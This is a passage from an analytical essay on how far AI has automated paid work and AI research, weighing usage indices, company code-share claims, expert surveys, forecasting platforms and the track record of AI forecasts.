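Usage records, unlike revenue, can distinguish automation from assistance. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of conversations with Claude, classifies a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the person works through the task with Claude, for example by asking for explanations or revising a draft. In the September 2025 report, automation made up about half of use in the Claude app and 77 percent of use by businesses that had connected Claude to their own software.

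The 77 percent is a share of AI use, while Davidson's percentage is a share of all paid work. If businesses used Claude for 2 percent of their workers' tasks by value and automated 77 percent of those, the automated share would be about 1.5 percent. The index also doesn't cover what happens after a conversation, so Anthropic would count a one-message request for a complete report as automation even if the employee then spent the afternoon correcting it. The rise in business use does suggest that firms are willing to let AI finish some tasks without a person in the conversation, which is a necessary step toward the milestone.

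The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. A firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts as much in this series as a firm that has automated half its office work, so the figure doesn't show how much work is automated. If the 22 percent of firms employed 22 percent of workers and had each automated a twentieth of their work, the automated share of all work would be 1.1 percent. If each had automated a fifth, it would be 4.4 percent.

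The series is more useful as evidence of the pace of adoption. At 4 percentage points every eight months, all US firms would be using AI in about 13 years. AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than that, probably in large part because existing users began to use AI more, though consumers and firms in other countries also contributed.

Executives report that AI has had little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The formulas for the minimum gain from automation can convert this figure into a share of tasks. In an economy with only mental work, firms would gain 1.4 percent by automating about 1.4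 percent of tasks. If physical capital accounts for half of production, as in Davidson's rough figures, the same gain corresponds to automating about 3 percent. The executives therefore expect actual automation to stay far below 20 percent until about 2029. They may be wrong, and their answers don't show what AI could do if firms tried harder to use it.

Cunningham and colleagues want records of which tasks firms use AI for, linked to what those firms produce. Such data could show whether a firm that uses AI to process invoices gets through more of them or needs fewer clerks.

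### More code, but few more finished products

Software is a good place to look for effects on output, because developers leave detailed records and adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

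A bottleneck would explain why coding activity rose more than releases. Before releasing a program, a team also has to decide what to build, test it, fix what fails and agree that it is ready. If coding made up about 31 percent of the work behind a release, then with Davidson's elasticity of two-thirds, 2.8 times as much coding would raise releases by 30 percent. Unlimited coding would only about double them. This calculation is not from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, but it shows that a large effect on one task is compatible with a modest effect on the product.

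Some of the extra activity may also have little value. AI makes it easy to write code that a developer later throws away or release a program that nobody wants. The downloads support this explanation, but they measure value imperfectly, since a program built for one company's staff may be very useful with only a few downloads.

The study suggests that counting activity can overstate the task share. A developer who produces 2.8 times as much code has not necessarily handed 64 percent of the job to AI, which is the share the minimum-gain formula would give if coding were the whole job. For the 30 percent rise in releases, the same formula would give 23 percent, and even this may be too high if the additional releases are less valuable than the earlier ones.

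### Code written by AI inside AI companies

AI companies publish figures that look much closer to full automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude's share of the code the company merged into its shared software was more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

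Cunningham and colleagues also cite Favaro and Clark for a roughly eightfold rise in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all handwritten, and 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the 800, the engineer still wrote 160 by hand, more than in 2024. An eightfold rise and an 80 percent share are therefore compatible with Claude having replaced none of the coding that people did in 2024, although engineers probably do write less by hand.

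Lines of code are also a poor measure of value. One line that fixes a failing training run may be worth more than 1,000 lines of routine tests. Engineers are also paid for work that adds no lines, since someone still has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it.

Productivity surveys avoid counting lines of code but rely on people's impressions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. By the minimum-gain formula, this implies that AI had automated at most 29 to 50 percent of their work. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies a limit of 75 percent. These limits are lower if people exaggerate their gains.

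OpenAI's use of computing power is harder to exaggerate. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company probably wouldn't have increased that share so much if its researchers found the help worthless. But OpenAI didn't give the starting share. It can't have been above 1 percent, because the share would then have grown to more than 100 percent, and if it was 0.01 percent, it grew to only 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the company still spends little on this computing compared with what it spends on people and experiments.

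### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from an index that tries to measure automation across all of Anthropic's research by sorting work according to how much Claude does on its own. People still supervise the work Claude leads, which Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to rate the work.

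Anthropic's 26 percent is above Davidson's 20 percent threshold for AI R&D, but the two figures are comparable only if Anthropic weights work by what people earned doing it and if people do almost none of the work that Claude leads. Supervision is human work, so some of the 26 percent would not count. Davidson's threshold also includes hardware research, and he thought the world spent five times as much on that as on AI software. If every AI company had reached 26 percent in software and AI had automated no hardware research, the combined share would be about 4 percent on his figures.

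The speed of the rise is striking but hard to interpret. If the automated share followed the S-shaped curve from the simpler model of AI R&D described earlier, a rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months would put 99 percent automation in mid-2027, more than five years before that model's median date. But the share of work above a threshold can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. If many projects in February were just below the level at which Claude counts as leading, a small improvement would have moved them all above it, and the next group of projects may be much further below. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing the share of work at every level each month, along with a sample rated by people who hadn't seen the model's ratings.

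In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI based this assessment on its own measurements.

Help Net Security's report on the announcement adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Since this counts only successes, AI must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of this length without help, and fewer still if many attempts failed. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't show how much human work remained. For Davidson's measure, the hours people spent on each task would be more informative than whether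 they stepped in.

An intern is also a lower standard than the thresholds for automated research. Interns do tasks that someone else has chosen and defined, and a company with thousands of them can still need its senior researchers.

### Checks on the companies' claims

If AI were doing a large part of the research, AI should be improving faster. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, uses a similar standard, under which AI must compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rough outside check, shows no sustained doubling of progress since coding agents came into wide use. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, while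 a doubling would have required about 28.

Epoch AI calculated that growth in the best score had sped up earlier, and was about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Coding agents such as Claude Code can't have caused that speedup, because they didn't arrive until 2025. Steady progress also doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing. Research may have become harder at the same time, and AI's help could have prevented a slowdown. Work that agents did in the summer of 2026 also may not affect a released model until 2027.

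Independent researchers have also given AI whole research projects. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 investigate research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

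These results are compatible with the companies' reports. An AI that did all the engineering would write most of the code, finish many assigned tasks and save researchers a great deal of time, but it would still fail to produce acceptable research if it could not judge which experiments would answer the question. There were only two cases, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach because they had worked on the same questions. But that work also made them well placed to judge what a good answer would need. In four earlier attempts at autonomous research, Trehan and Chopra (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it.

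AI may be getting better at such choices. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions at points in real AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than steering all of it. In tests of complete tasks, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or score higher, but it rarely solves complex debugging problems.

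The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's own data on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI's increased coding at OpenAI has not yet brought a matching increase in its ability to do research. The gap would resemble the one between coding activity and software releases. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason more AI labor might add little. AI's improvements to an algorithm may quickly run into diminishing returns, because agents find the easy gains in the first hours and achieve much less when run for longer or in greater numbers.

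### Better measurements of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure the automation of AI R&D and its effects. They divide the research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, roughly following a 2024 study by David Owen of Epoch AI. Code shares mostly measure the automation of experiment design, which includes writing and debugging software.

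A company could estimate a task share from this list. Suppose 20 percent of researchers' pay is for working on ideas, 40 percent for designing experiments, 20 percent for running them and 20 percent for analyzing results. If AI takes over half of the design work and a quarter of the analysis, it has automated 25 percent of the research, though it might also be writing 80 percent of the code. The four activities are much coarser than Davidson's tasks, but this calculation would still be closer to his measure than a count of lines of code.

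To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. A company could then track how many hours go to writing code, planning experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. A steady shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss a researcher thinking about a problem on a walk, and a company that changed its priorities could see the same shift without any new automation. Employees might also object to being watched.

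Records of money and staff are easier to collect. One measure is the capital share:

capital share = spending on computing for R&D ÷ all spending on R&D

A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60 percent. If AI replaces researchers, that share should rise. But it would also rise, to 80 percent, if the company kept every researcher and spent another $10 billion on a large training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining the capital share with a breakdown of computing by purpose. Growth in the computing used to run AI for the company's own staff, especially relative to the computing used to serve customers, would be clearer evidence of automated research.

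Growth in a company's research staff is weak evidence against automation. Full automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers, but before then the number may rise, because AI makes each researcher more productive and therefore more worth hiring. A company could automate 90 percent of its research tasks and still hire more people to do the other 10 percent.

Experiments would show more about AI's capability than records of use do. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the other two groups on a wide range of tasks, people would no longer add much to that work. If the mixed teams did clearly better, AI would still be some way from automating it. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the results depend on who takes part and how the teams have to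 work together.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to record which actions AI may take without approval, such as starting a training run, and how much it influences major decisions. These records matter for automation because the last research tasks left to humans may be a few decisions that take little time. A company could report that AI does 98 percent of the work, measured in hours, while every project still waits for a person to choose its direction. Automating that choice could greatly speed up research but would raise the reported share by only 2 percentage points.

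Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish different figures, to help show whether AI is accelerating its own development: how fast their algorithms improve, how much of their research budget goes to people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. AI's share of advances would be the hardest to define, because most advances involve both people and AI, but it would measure results instead of activity.

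Companies would have to collect almost all of this data themselves, and they have reasons to report figures that are too high, which can attract investors and staff, or too low, which may keep regulators away. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations verify the results or run the surveys using a common method, and that companies share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. Most of the measures also record automation after it has happened, so the figures might arrive too late to serve as a warning if research sped up sharply once AI took over the last human decisions.

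## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Many published dates for full automation are people's own estimates, which researchers collect by surveying experts, questioning the same panel every month, or gathering predictions on a public website. Most of the questions are about an endpoint close to the 100 percent milestone, but their definitions of it differ, and small differences in wording can change the estimates by decades.

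### From individual answers to a date

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability, then average the curves.

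When a survey averages people's probabilities, a few firm sceptics can make its published median date later. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 90, 50 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the survey's median date is 2040. If the third person had said 1 percent, the average would have been 47 percent and the date would have been later, even though the middle person's answer was the same.

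Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to forecasts and averaging them both require judgment calls. For example, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, which always approaches a probability of 100 percent eventually, so it can't represent the view that full automation may never happen.

The form of the question affects forecasts even more. In 2023, people asked to name years put one milestone 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

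### Two questions about full automation

The surveys cover two endpoints. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions come with instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

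| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first forecast date for automating occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The newest figures appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, before most coding agents existed, and published them in September 2026. About 10 percent of the researchers it invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find respondents.

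The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier. Over the same year, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of this difference was unavoidable. Respondents expected AI to do most of the specific tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier.

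Another survey, conducted in 2019, supports the older dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines could do every or almost every task people can do now.

Both AI Impacts endpoints are harder to reach than Davidson's 100 percent milestone in two respects. They include physical work, and they require machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. They are easier in another respect, because they don't require enough hardware to replace everyone. The 2042 date is close to the 2043 median from Davidson's simulations, but the two dates are for different events, so their closeness is only weak evidence for either.

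### Why the two answers are decades apart

A machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, unless an occupation involves something more than its tasks. Even deciding which patient to see next, as a nurse does, is a task. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations surprising and don't know what causes it.

Respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and dated the actual replacement of workers. The mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the question asks only about feasibility. But slow adoption would probably not explain the whole gap. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that the personal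 computer took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them, and even the smallest gap in the table is 56 years.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Most respondents were evidently not thinking of physical work, although as AI researchers they may overrate the difficulty of their own field. This is some evidence against another possibility, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.

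The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be especially difficult to automate. People who answered the question about tasks did not answer these earlier questions. A person who has just thought of a job that seems almost impossible to automate might well give a very late date for automating all occupations.

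In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10 percent chance that every task could be automated by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years. At 50 percent, the gap is 69 years, which fits the explanation that it comes mostly from doubts about whether the hardest work will ever become automatable.

Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could account for some of the difference, but respondents would have to expect severe disruption for the instruction to explain a gap of half a century. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking a random half of respondents to consider specific occupations before they answer the question about tasks. Without such a test, the gap can't be used to estimate how long AI will take to spread through the economy.

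### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 experts in AI, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

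In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AGI that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians.

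| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that this AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The years apply only if most panelists come to agree before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80 percent and their median year was 2050, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. They also gave a 75 percent chance by 2065 on the same condition, which is about 60 percent without it. Interpolating between these figures puts the unconditional 50 percent chance around 2057. These estimates are approximate, since the person with the median probability need not be the person with the median year.

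Like Davidson's 100 percent milestone, the definition covers only mental work. It requires much better performance than AI would need to replace an ordinary worker, but it allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and to cost more than people do. A majority of the panel must also agree that the definition has been met, which could happen years after such AI exists if panelists dispute the evidence.

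Forecasts of what a panel will think are easy to misread as forecasts of what will happen. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate what percentage of the panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 30 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

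### Metaculus and its tests for general AI

Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time. Each question has criteria for deciding when the event has happened. In late July 2026, the site's median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

Neither question requires AI to do paid work. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weaker question requires a single system to have several skills that a typical college graduate has, such as solving the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain how it works. The stronger question adds a robotics test. An AI could pass the weaker test without being able to keep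 a hospital's records, and one that can't play the game could still automate a great deal of office work.

The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires someone to test the system and announce the result publicly. Its forecast date can therefore move later even while AI improves, if nobody tests the newest model on an old video game. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved more than a year later.

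### Erdil's estimate for remote work

Ege Erdil, co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argued in 2025 that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. He gave it a 30 percent chance within ten years. Remote work excludes the mental part of physical jobs, such as diagnosing a plumbing problem, so this target is somewhat narrower than Davidson's.

Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US, and Erdil estimates that they pay roughly $20 trillion worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the rate he measured, it would reach that worldwide amount in seven or eight years. He doubts that it will, because fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' combined revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com boom.

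He finds it most plausible that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. Suppose revenue must double seven times and the first doubling takes one year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30 percent after each doubling, they take about 26 years.

His second argument concerns hardware. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the multi-step research that AI agents do. Erdil therefore expects AI to need about as much computation as the human brain for the last tasks it learns. He estimates that Nvidia's data center chips could match only about 4 million brains at the end of 2024. If chip prices keep falling at their usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, the world's chips could have about ten times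 the computing power of all human brains combined in 20 years.

Erdil's timeline would shorten if AI could greatly speed up its own development without many more chips. He gives about a 10 percent chance that algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months at some point in the decade while the world's computing power no more than doubles. He thinks a shortage of experiments and real-world data will usually prevent this.

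The revenue argument is the weaker of the two. Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI rather than the work AI does, and the date depends heavily on when the slowdown begins. Cunningham and colleagues cite roughly threefold yearly growth in AI companies' own revenue, which does not yet show the slowdown he expected, though OpenAI's flat sales in late 2026 might be an early sign of one. The hardware argument needs fewer assumptions about markets, but it fails if AI learns to do most mental work with much less computation than a brain uses.

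### Asking about part of the work

Few surveys cover partial automation. One that does, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), predates Davidson's report. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of all paid human tasks that would be feasible to automate.

| Share of paid tasks | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | Already feasible in 2018 |
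| 40% | 2023 |
| 60% | 2028 |
| 90% | 2043 |
| 99% | 2068 |

According to these answers, AI had passed the 20 percent threshold five years before Davidson put the share below 1 percent. The respondents probably used a much looser standard than he did. Their answers resemble the exposure ratings that economists later produced.

The later dates suggest that going from 90 to 99 percent would take 25 years, as long as going from 21.5 to 90 percent. The straight line in GATE implies that this last stretch would be much quicker.

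The 20 percent milestone is harder to judge than the 100 percent milestone. One valuable task that AI can't do is enough to show that it hasn't reached 100 percent. Judging whether it has reached 20 percent requires measuring the full share of valuable work it can do, and two careful judges could easily arrive at 12 and 28 percent. Panelists would face the same problem, although their vote would formally settle the question.

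Forecasts of actual use are easier to check. Portfolio reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. The 18 percent includes work that people still do during assisted hours, so it is not a forecast of the 20 percent milestone. If AI saved a quarter of the labor in those hours, it would be doing 4.5 percent of total work.

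Astral Codex Ten offers one person's estimate, measured in jobs rather than tasks, of how far AI use will lag behind AI ability. It gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then a 50 percent chance that it will do half of those jobs within ten years of that point.

### Forecasts for automated AI research

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study on whether AI progress would speed up sharply. They asked participants for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 8 percent among ten superforecasters.

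This standard is hard to meet because effective compute includes hardware. Suppose hardware and algorithms had contributed equally to past growth. If hardware kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast to triple the overall rate. Both groups thought hardware progress was unlikely to speed up much.

Both groups then gave the forecasts they would make if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the AI forecasters' median barely moved, from 20 to 20.5 percent. METR concluded that such a test would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. That conclusion rests on the answers of very few people, and some of their answers to other questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the same figures as evidence that experts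 disagree.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading AI companies, but 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. OpenAI has a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is. Both companies can see unreleased systems, but they benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

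Respondents to a poll with looser definitions gave still earlier answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 26.2 percent thought AI could already speed up its own development, and 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and did not require it to do every task or every job.

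### How accurate these forecasters have been

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

The institute's newer panel made a similar error on difficult programming problems. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The sample was small, however, as the model solved five of only 15 problems.

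In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of programming task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. If the length kept doubling every four months, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

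These errors suggest that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, but they don't show by how much. A benchmark score can rise quickly while AI still fails at the rest of a job, as the gap between extra code and finished software showed. Neither group has been consistently better. The superforecasters were further off on the mathematics contest, but they expect eight-hour programming tasks sooner than the experts do.

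Forecasts of general AI have also been too early. According to The Decoder, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then to January 2026. In April 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median of April 2028.

The long-range forecasts can't yet be judged in the same way. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, meaning whether events that people call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. They see some value in the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, forecasting sites and compute-based models. But the people behind these methods read the same news and often each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

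Individual forecasters have changed the direction of their revisions within months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, before moving them earlier in 2026. Their group's November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.
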